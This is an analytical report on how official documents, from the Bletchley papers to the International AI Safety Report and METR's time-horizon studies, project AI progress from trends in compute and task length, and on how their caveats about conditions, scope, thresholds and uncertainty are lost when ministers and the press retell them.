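# "If current trends continue": how government documents project AI progress and how their caveats get lost

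## What "if current trends continue" says and what it leaves open

Governments and international bodies regularly assess what the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, what harm they might cause and how much more capable they may become. One of the broadest assessments is the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The UK also has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), and a Government Office for Science that writes scenarios for policymakers. These bodies cannot test the AI systems of 2030, but they can measure something that has grown at a steady pace, such as the computing power used to train a model, and calculate where it would stand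 in 2030 at the same pace. The result usually comes with a condition, such as "if current trends continue".

An author who writes "if current trends continue" reports the result of a calculation without saying whether the trend will continue. A minister or journalist can leave out those four words without changing any numbers, and the audience then hears a prediction. In this report, a retelling is any later version of a document's claim, such as a summary, press release, speech or news report. To judge what a retelling has lost, a reader has to know what kind of statement the original was and what caveats it included.

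### One statement in four forms

Statisticians faced this problem long before AI forecasters did. In *Who knows the impact of Brexit?*, Nash (2019) explained why the population figures of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) are projections, not predictions. The ONS had just projected that the population would rise from 66.4 million in mid-2018 to 69.4 million in mid-2028. It assumed net migration of 190,000 a year, the average of the previous 25 years, and left out Brexit because opinions on its effect differed and nobody could know which was right. Readers who expected more or less migration could use variant projections.

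Institutions distinguish projections from forecasts in slightly different ways. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Forecasts and projections*, a projection extends past data as if past trends continued, while a forecast also allows for future policy changes. In the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it "most likely". The World Bank's climate glossary adds that projections depend on assumptions that may never come true. The IPCC's distinction suits AI documents better, because a speechwriter is unlikely to add a policy change to a projection but can easily change "could" to "will".

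An extrapolation carries a measured past trend forward. A conditional projection states what would follow if a named condition held, without claiming that it will. A forecast states what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. A scenario describes a possible future without claiming that it is the likely one. The table puts one statement into all four forms, starting from rounded figures in the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, complete software tasks that take a skilled person 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and the length of task they can complete at that success rate has doubled roughly every seven months. The 60% in the forecast is invented for the example.

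| Form | The statement |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation | The task length doubled every seven months up to December 2025, and the same line reaches about 190 hours in December 2030. |
| Conditional projection | If the task length goes on doubling every seven months, AI agents will complete software tasks of about 190 hours, 80% of the time, in December 2030. |
| Forecast | There is a 60% chance that by December 2030 AI agents will complete software tasks of 190 hours or more, 80% of the time. |
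| Scenario | It is 2030. AI agents finish software projects that would take a person a month, and engineers spend their days checking the results. |

If agents manage only 20 hours in December 2030, the forecaster will lose some credibility, but the conditional projection won't be false, because its condition wasn't met. When the condition is the trend itself, as it is here, only bad data or bad arithmetic can make the projection false. That protects the author more than it helps a planner, who needs to know how likely the trend is to continue. Scenario reports leave the same gap, though they usually acknowledge it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures and puts estimates of their likelihood outside its scope.

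### The three trends

Official documents mostly extrapolate from training compute, algorithmic efficiency and "scaling laws". Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the largest models it has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. The Government Office for Science reports growth of more than 400% a year since 2010, which is about the same rate. Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, has improved by two to six times a year. Compute and efficiency are inputs, and the documents connect them to what models can do through scaling laws, which are observed relationships between the size of a training run and the resulting scores. These relationships may not hold at sizes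 nobody has tried.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which evaluators score models. Scores measure ability more directly than compute does, but they make poor trend lines. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models soon ace a new test, someone writes a harder one, and the two sets of scores do not connect. On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, the best models went from under 2% in 2024 to about 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and no score can pass 100%. To avoid these problems, the research organisation Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one index, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the resulting scale is harder to interpret. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the record on Epoch's index in November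 2026 was 174, a number whose unit a minister would struggle to explain.

AI models succeed less often as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a stated level, with length measured as the time a skilled human would need. METR, a US non-profit evaluator, publishes the series of time-horizon estimates that many official documents cite. The measure probably appeals to governments largely because hours of human work need no explanation.

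### Six kinds of caveat

Authors qualify such projections in six ways, and a retelling can keep or lose each of them separately.

Bengio and colleagues make their projection conditional when they write that agents could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030 "if this trend continues". In a blog post on 1 December 2026, after two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, AISI's staff wrote that they saw "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Read strictly, this describes the state of the evidence, but it has no "if", and most people will take it to mean that the acceleration will last.

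The trend covers only what the benchmark measures. After quoting METR's figures, the Government Office for Science warns that the benchmark is specific to its tasks and does not imply the same autonomy across real-world domains. METR itself lists differences between its tasks and real work: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few involve scarce resources. Witkin quotes this list against METR in *Against the METR graph*. The wording on scope can shift within a single document. In an annex, the Government Office for Science says the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling about every seven months "across many domains", just after a more general warning that benchmarks may not fully reflect usefulness in the real world.

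A time horizon should also be reported with its success threshold, the success rate (usually 50% or 80%) at which evaluators measure it. The most capable systems that Bengio and colleagues describe succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes. A writer who omits the threshold can report either figure for the same systems. Bengio and colleagues add that even 80% is probably too low for many professional settings.

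The measurements are also uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Part of the problem is the human timings used for comparison. Nguyen and Fithian counted 29% of METR's tasks as having no valid human timings, and for these METR used an expert's value instead. They also found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The problem grows as models improve. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

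A break risk is a named reason why a trend might slow, stop or speed up. Bengio and colleagues mention data, energy and above all money as possible causes of a slowdown, since the largest training runs already cost around $500 million in compute and the next generation may cost $1–10 billion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats time horizon growth as proportional to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

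Progress can also outpace the trend. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on AI that builds AI gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. The OECD used historical analogues for both in the scenarios it drew up with Bengio's team. Passenger aircraft gained speed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. A document that lists only reasons for a slowdown can lead readers to treat the trend line as an upper limit.

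The last caveat is that experts disagree. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters judged whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. People also disagree about the shape of the curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then flattens, to METR's data and projects a plateau in the near future. The sigmoid fits past data better than METR's curve does, but the paper concedes that the comparison is not rigorous because the sigmoid model has more parameters. As Bogaart and colleagues noted, Epoch's index had not plateaued by November 2026, when the new record was above the earlier trend.

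### The arithmetic of doubling

Projecting a time horizon takes one formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, d is the doubling time in months and H(t) is the horizon after t months. The following example is stylised, with round inputs, and is not anyone's forecast. It starts from a horizon of 30 minutes at 80% success in December 2025, so H₀ is 0.5 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, there are 24/7, or 3.43, doublings in 24 months. That multiplies the horizon by about 10.8, to about 5.4 hours in December 2027. After 60 months there have been 8.57 doublings, so the multiplier is about 380 and the horizon is about 190 hours, a little under five 40-hour weeks.

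With a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles 15 times in sixty months. It grows by a factor of 32,768 to about 16,400 hours, which is eight years of full-time work for one person. The table also includes a doubling time of 14 months, which would result if compute growth halved and the horizon's growth rate halved with it.

| Doubling time | After 24 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|
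| 14 months | 1.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 7 months | 5.4 hours | 190 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours | 16,400 hours |

The projection is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting value, because the doubling time is in the exponent and the starting value multiplies the result only once. If the true horizon in December 2025 was an hour, twice METR's estimate, the figure for 2030 would go from 190 to 380 hours, and every milestone would arrive seven months earlier. On the figures above, moving from an 80% to a 50% threshold multiplies the horizon by about five, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies the 2030 result by 86. To get the same increase from the starting value alone, agents would have needed a horizon of 43 hours in December 2025 instead of half an hour. After two years, the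 horizon projected with a four-month doubling time is six times the one projected with seven months, and that ratio doubles about every nine months.

The doubling time is hard to estimate. METR (2026) fitted its trend at 50% success from different starting years and got 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The interval around the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, and projections from its two ends differ about 50-fold after five years. The starting month can matter as much. Lee dates a horizon of four minutes to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, whereas the Government Office for Science starts from about four minutes in March 2024. Both end at 12 hours in February 2026. Both may well be right, since METR's estimates for two successive versions of GPT-4 are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes and the frontier seems to have barely moved for a while. But a 180-fold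 rise means a doubling every 4.7 months if it took 35 months, and every 3.1 months if it took 23. After five years, projections at those two rates differ about a hundredfold. Nash faced the same choice with migration and took the 25-year average, because the latest few years could be unrepresentative. METR has no average that long to use, since its series begins in 2019.

An error in the doubling time affects the projected date of reaching a given horizon less than it affects the horizon projected for a given date. The time to reach a horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, so the error carries over in proportion and does not compound. Going from half an hour to a 40-hour working week takes 6.3 doublings. In the stylised example, agents get there in August 2029 with a seven-month doubling time and in January 2028 with a four-month one, a difference of 19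 months.

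## Projections of compute growth, from the 2023 Bletchley summit to January 2025

Before METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, officials who wanted to quantify future AI progress mostly projected its inputs, especially training compute.

### The Bletchley papers

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Officials wrote the government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, which carried a note that it was not a policy position. *Frontier AI* reports that training compute had grown 55-million-fold in ten years, that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given result each year, and that training datasets had grown by more than 50% a year. It gives no figure for future training compute and says only that rapid progress was "likely to continue for several years". By the definitions above that is a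 forecast, though it gives no probability.

The officials argued that progress came from algorithms, spending, hardware and improvements after training, so a limit on any one of them would probably not stop it. They hardly hedged their projections for the next few years, writing that investment in AI "will continue to grow rapidly". They were much more careful about the period after 2030, when they thought keeping up the pace would probably take new approaches, because a single training run would cost hundreds of billions of pounds and developers would need more good data than the internet readily provides. But they also said progress could speed up, because AI systems might automate part of AI research.

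They wrote that scaling laws had held over many orders of magnitude, but that nobody knew how long the trend would last. They added that the trend predicted average performance and could not be used to predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain. They also recorded disagreement among researchers, many of whom, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match humans generally within twenty years.

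The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote the annexes on the future for the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) and avoided projecting a trend. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) describes models as likely to become more capable in the short term. For the years to 2030, GO-Science set out key uncertainties and a range of scenarios, after talking to more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* gives the reason: "We don't know what the most advanced models will be capable of". The government added that report to the *Frontier AI* web page only in April 2025. A year later, GO-Science replaced the scenarios because, it said, the AI landscape had "changed profoundly" since 2023.

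Little of this reached the summit's publicity. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), opens with bullet points about the paper, its use of intelligence assessments and a speech by Rishi Sunak. The bullet points contain no outlook for scaling, with or without caveats. In its statement as chair of the summit, the UK government called the paper "an initial step" towards a shared understanding of the risks.

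### The interim report of May 2024

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international scientific report, and 75 experts contributed to the interim version. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) gave yearly growth rates for three inputs: about 4x for training compute, 2.5x for training dataset size and 1.5x to 3x for algorithmic efficiency. It projected that, if recent trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the most compute-intensive models published in 2023, using methods that were 3 to 20 times more compute-efficient.

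The projections roughly match the growth rates. Fourfold annual growth from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026 gives a factor of 64, which is within the range of 40 to 100. A factor of 40 takes two years and eight months, which fits a start in May 2024, the month of publication. A factor of 100 takes three years and four months, which fits a start in September 2023. The efficiency range fits the later start. Over two years and eight months, growth of 1.5x a year gives a factor of about 3, and 3x a year gives about 19. Over three full years, the upper figure would have been 27.

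The wording of the baseline changes in the same way. The executive summary compares against models published in 2023, but the chapter on future capabilities compares against models "currently published". The difference matters because compute that grows 4x a year grows by almost 80% in five months. A reader who combined the factor of 100 with the later baseline would be assuming growth of 5.6x a year.

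Readers also have to multiply the two factors themselves to get the total growth in inputs, which ranges from 120-fold to 2,000-fold. Most of that range comes from algorithmic efficiency, which is the harder of the two to measure.

Other figures in the interim report imply different growth rates. Bengio and his team compared about 10¹⁵ FLOP in 2010 with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, a ten-billion-fold rise, which is 5.9x a year rather than 4x. (The 55-million-fold rise in the Bletchley paper also works out at 5.9x a year.) The 2010 figure is an average for notable models and the 2023 figure is for the largest model with a publicly reported compute budget, so the comparison overstates the trend. Three years at 5.9x a year would bring a 200-fold increase. The report's figures for datasets imply three growth rates: 2.5x a year, tenfold every three years (2.2x a year), and a rise from two billion to three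 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, between 2017 and 2023 (3.4x a year). The team noted that the data could not show whether compute growth had changed over a shorter period such as the 2020s. That caveat matters a good deal for a projection of less than three years, but the executive summary omits it.

The summary names four bottlenecks directly after the projection: data, AI chips, capital and local energy capacity. The body gives some figures for their size.

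- Data: developers already trained on trillions of words, and some researchers expected a shortage of good online text to slow scaling by 2030. Possible remedies included going over the same text up to four times, using text that models had generated, and training on images, video and sound.
- Chips: a new fabrication plant takes three to five years to build, so supply responds slowly to demand.
- Capital: the largest technology companies had enough cash to scale up the latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times. Beyond that, finance would be harder to find.
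- Energy: one company had bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, enough for a run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. Keeping up the pace for more than a few years would take more.

On these figures, none of the bottlenecks looked likely to keep compute from reaching the 2026 projection, though the projection's upper end would use all the power in the largest deal the team cited. The bottlenecks would become a problem after 2026.

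### The report of January 2025

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had 96 contributors and kept the fourfold growth rate. It projected that, if recent trends continued, the largest models at the end of 2026 would take roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023's largest, and those in 2030 would take 10,000 times as much.

The January 2025 report kept the growth rate given in the interim report eight months earlier, but it replaced the range for 2026 with a single figure, a factor of 100, which had been the top of that range. Fourfold annual growth for three years from the end of 2023 gives only 64. The 2030 figure of 10,000 is too low, since seven years of growth would give about 16,000. Both figures fit the same growth rate if the starting point is September 2023, because compute would then reach 100 times its starting level at the end of 2026 and 10,000 times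 in spring 2030. They are defensible as round numbers, but a policymaker who compared the two editions could easily have concluded that the projection for 2026 had risen, when only the rounding had changed.

The estimate for algorithmic efficiency also went from a range to a single figure. The team now gave 3x a year, which it noted was more uncertain than its other estimates, for a total gain of about 27x by the end of 2026. The estimate was based on a finding, also used in the interim report, that the compute needed for a fixed level of language performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Halving every eight months is a gain of about 2.8x a year, so rounding up to 3x raises the three-year total from about 23x to 27x. The efficiency projection covers exactly three years, while the compute projection covers three years and four months.

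Which hedges a reader sees depends on how far into the document they read, but all five versions in the table keep the condition that the trend continues.

| Version | Compared with | Compute projection | Hedges beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, executive summary | largest models published in 2023 | 40–100x by end of 2026 | bottlenecks in data, chips, capital and energy |
| May 2024, chapter on future capabilities | largest models "currently published" | 40–100x by end of 2026 | the same bottlenecks, and regulation |
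| January 2025, executive summary | largest models of 2023 | about 100x by end of 2026, 10,000x by 2030 | bottlenecks in data, chips, capital and energy |
| January 2025, key information on future capabilities | largest models of 2023 | the same | "likely feasible" but "not guaranteed"; probably infeasible after the 2020s |
| January 2025, section on recent trends | GPT-4 | about the same | effect on capabilities unclear; returns may not justify the cost |

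A finance ministry would want the last row, which is the hardest to find. Even if developers can physically achieve a 10,000-fold increase, investors may not pay for it, and if they do, nobody can be sure what the resulting model will be able to do.

The projection also left out a change in how developers used compute. After the writing team finished on 5 December 2024, but before publication, OpenAI announced early results for o3, a model that does much better on hard reasoning tests when it uses more compute on each problem. Bengio added a chair's note that took the results as evidence that the pace of AI progress might stay high or even accelerate. A figure for training compute does not count the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. The executive summary acknowledges this and warns that total use could be higher.

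### Epoch AI's analysis of the limits

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* is the source of the view that a 10,000-fold increase was feasible. It estimated the largest training run that four constraints would allow by 2030, but did not forecast what developers would do. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which is 10,000 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or so that GPT-4 probably took. In the table, an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and latency is the unavoidable delay in each training step, which limits how many steps fit into a few months.

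| Constraint | Epoch's range for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
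| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

The projected 10,000-fold increase is below the whole range for latency and inside the ranges for power, chips and data. It is therefore "likely feasible", but the trend would break if any one of those three turned out to be at its low estimate. With only 2 gigawatts across several sites, training runs would stop growing at about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, which the trend reaches in early 2028.

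Epoch AI expected power to run short first. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that cluster drew 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be about four times as efficient, a simpler number format would double that efficiency, and the run would last three times as long. It would therefore need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts.

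Epoch expected US data centre capacity to grow by 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run. That would give the run 8 gigawatts, more than the 6 it needs. But Epoch considered growth of anything from 10% to 30% a year achievable. At 10%, total capacity would be about 71 gigawatts, leaving 11 for AI and, with the same shares, less than 3 for the largest run. Epoch pointed out that cloud companies could take capacity away from other customers.

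Epoch did not assess whether developers would choose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The International AI Safety Report keeps this caveat in its key information, where it describes scaling as feasible "depending on investment and policy decisions". It is less exact about power, stating that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts. That matches Epoch's range for what a single site could supply, but Epoch estimated that the run would need 6 gigawatts.

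Epoch AI later went from judging that continued growth was feasible to forecasting it. Its *AI in 2030* says that exponential growth "will likely continue to 2030" across all the key trends. According to the report, the most credible reasons for a break in these trends are a change in investors' mood or tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a shift in how developers make AI, such as substantial automation of research.

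### What ministers and the press passed on

The ministerial forewords to both international reports used none of the projections. In May 2024 Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, referred to "rapid advancements" in AI and praised the report for showing the gaps in current knowledge. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, expected AI to change the world in unforeseen ways. The January 2025 foreword, published under the name of Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, notes that capabilities had kept growing and that experts still disagreed on AI's trajectory. The short lists of findings at the front of the two reports give no compute multiples either. The January list includes only the hedged claim that further scaling may remain physically feasible for at least several years.

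These forewords preserved the caveats better than the claims, perhaps because a factor of 100 in training compute, unlike hours of human work, means little to most people.

The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, kept the most important qualification in Epoch's analysis. It reported that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP "could be technically feasible" by the end of the decade, and named power and chip production as the main obstacles. On the forum LessWrong, the same analysis appeared with Epoch's answer, "yes", added to its title, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, though the text still had "will likely be feasible".

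### The 2026 projection against later estimates

In September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times as much as GPT-4. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have reached 32 times GPT-4 by then, so actual growth, about 3.6x a year on these estimates, was slightly below the trend. If fourfold growth had continued from that point, training compute would have reached 40 times GPT-4, the bottom of the interim report's range, in four months and 100 times GPT-4, the January 2025 projection, in a year. In autumn 2025, both projections were still on course to come true before the end of 2026.

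More recent evidence comes from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If the largest training run had grown only that fast since September 2025, it would use about 80 times GPT-4's training compute in December 2026, which is within the interim report's range but below the January figure. Training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while if developers give them a larger share of their chips or run them for longer. Developers could raise that share, since Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and answering users' requests each take about a third of AI's power. But the share cannot rise forever, so if chip sales kept growing 2.5x a year, training runs would eventually have to grow more slowly than 4x.

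The next report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes developments as largely consistent with the trajectories of January 2025. For compute, it cites data centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which show that companies intended to keep scaling but not how large any training run was.

The best model need not be the one trained with the most compute. Epoch judged that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Bengio's team wrote only that some models would reach the projected amount of compute, so GPT-5 does not contradict the projection. But it makes the projection a weaker guide to how capable the leading models will be, which is what most readers would use it for.

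These comparisons are all approximate because the developers of the largest models do not publish their training compute. The figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate, and both of Bengio's teams warned in the notes to their charts that estimates for undisclosed models could be wrong by a factor of five. If the GPT-4 figure alone were off by that much, the largest run of September 2025 would be anywhere from 5 to 125 times its size, which could mean anything from a sharp slowdown to a projection met more than a year early. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. The same run is 50 times the size of Inflection-2, which took 10²⁵ FLOP and was the largest model of 2023 with a publicly reported compute budget.

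Nobody outside the companies can test the efficiency projection. Testing it would require knowing how much compute a developer used for a recent model and how much the methods of 2023 would have needed for the same performance. Even the developer may not know the second figure, since finding out would mean training a very large model with outdated methods.

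## Task length becomes an official measure, 2025

In March 2025, METR introduced the time horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks to measure each task's length, then ran AI models on the same tasks. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By October, the team behind the International AI Safety Report was citing these results to governments.

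### How METR builds a time horizon

METR needed tasks of very different lengths, because the oldest model in the series, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, fails at almost anything that takes a person more than a few seconds. The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that took 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97, mostly from HCAST, METR's collection of tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, took between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven were research engineering problems that took eight hours each.

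Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average did the tasks while being timed. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR set each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length themselves instead.

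Each model then tries each task about eight times, with software around it that lets it run commands and see the results. METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a sliding score, it sets the pass mark at what skilled people achieved. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, p is the chance that the model completes it, and h and β are fitted to that model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

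Kwa and colleagues estimated that o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Across models, they found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86 and would give o3 an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. On the same curve, o3 would complete 98% of one-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model works, and models usually finish much faster.

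The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line through the points. The line's slope gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so o3's was 11.7 doublings longer after about six years. For 80% horizons, the doubling time is 204 days.

METR calculated the interval by randomly resampling its tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. If the suite contains unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out too short but the slope hardly changes, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. The 207-day estimate has changed slightly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (May 2025) quotes 212 days from METR's paper, whose current version includes o3.

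### How far the authors took the trend

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate is mid-2029, and the 80% interval starts in mid-2028. The interval ends in mid-2031 according to their introduction and in mid-2030 according to their discussion. Elsewhere they describe the interval as about two years wide, which fits mid-2030. If the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued, a one-month horizon could come as early as the start of 2027, but they have little confidence in that trend because it includes only seven leading models.

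The interval covers noise in the data and choices of method, but not future changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, the two factors to which the authors attribute most of their uncertainty. Their discussion includes both conditions, "if the trend continues and observed performance trends generalize to real-world tasks", but the abstract, which far more people read, includes only the second.

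They had reasons to worry about the second condition. The tasks differ from real work in the ways Witkin quoted against METR. In addition, few of them penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes while the agent works. To see how much this mattered, METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. This supports METR's estimate of how fast task length is growing more than its estimate of how long a task models can complete.

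METR's contractors were also new to the code. On a few real issues from one of METR's own repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. If that ratio held generally and the horizon doubled every seven months, a horizon measured in maintainers' time would reach any given length 16 to 29 months later than one measured in contractors' time.

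Only 14 of the original 170 tasks took eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). On the longer tasks, often more than half of the human attempts failed, and METR counted only the successful ones when estimating how long a task took. Kwa and colleagues thought this made long tasks look shorter than they were and might lead METR to underestimate progress.

Most work requires more than 50% reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* estimates that models can complete tasks of a given length at 80% reliability two doublings, or 14 months, after they can do so at 50%. Kwa and colleagues report that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a delay of 14 to 18 months. They could not measure horizons at 95% with any confidence. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa wrote that some tasks are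 worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length.

The researchers also expected the trend to speed up as models were trained specifically to act as agents and, eventually, as AI automated AI research. They thought slower growth in compute could hold it back, though better algorithms might make up some of the difference.

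### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism appeared on forums, where people who work on the measure often reply. *How to game the METR plot* focuses on horizons of one to four hours, the range the best models moved through in 2025. METR had only 14 tasks of that length, and their topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter agreed that the measurements were noisy and easy to game, but thought the conclusion that growth was exponential was hard to attack.

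METR tested part of this worry in March 2026 by leaving out its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that this changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models. For Claude Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because that model had done so well on the public research engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can change a result. Even if the lower figure is right, it sets the trend back by less than one doubling.

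*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* objects that the error bars are too wide to tell models apart. A reply estimated that the existing human timings took several researcher-years and expected the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors wrote that they had made about the minimum number of tasks needed for acceptable error bars.

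Kwa's defence in METR's note is stronger. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so it hardly matters for the long-run slope whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. But he also passes on his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that most of the long tasks have no human timings, so if METR's estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The defence therefore works much better for the seven-month trend than for the faster recent one.

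Another dispute concerns the shape of the curve. A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means exponential growth. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four curves, including one that bends upwards and one that levels off, fit the data equally well. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, while the upward-bending curve reaches it between July 2028 and March 2032.

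METR replies that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth did. It rejects a curve that levels off because nothing has slowed yet, and without a slowdown, small changes in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. This reply is stronger against predictions of a plateau than against predictions of acceleration. Kwa himself sees a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of tasks it could complete. He notes that in one model of AI timelines, changing the setting for that effect can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

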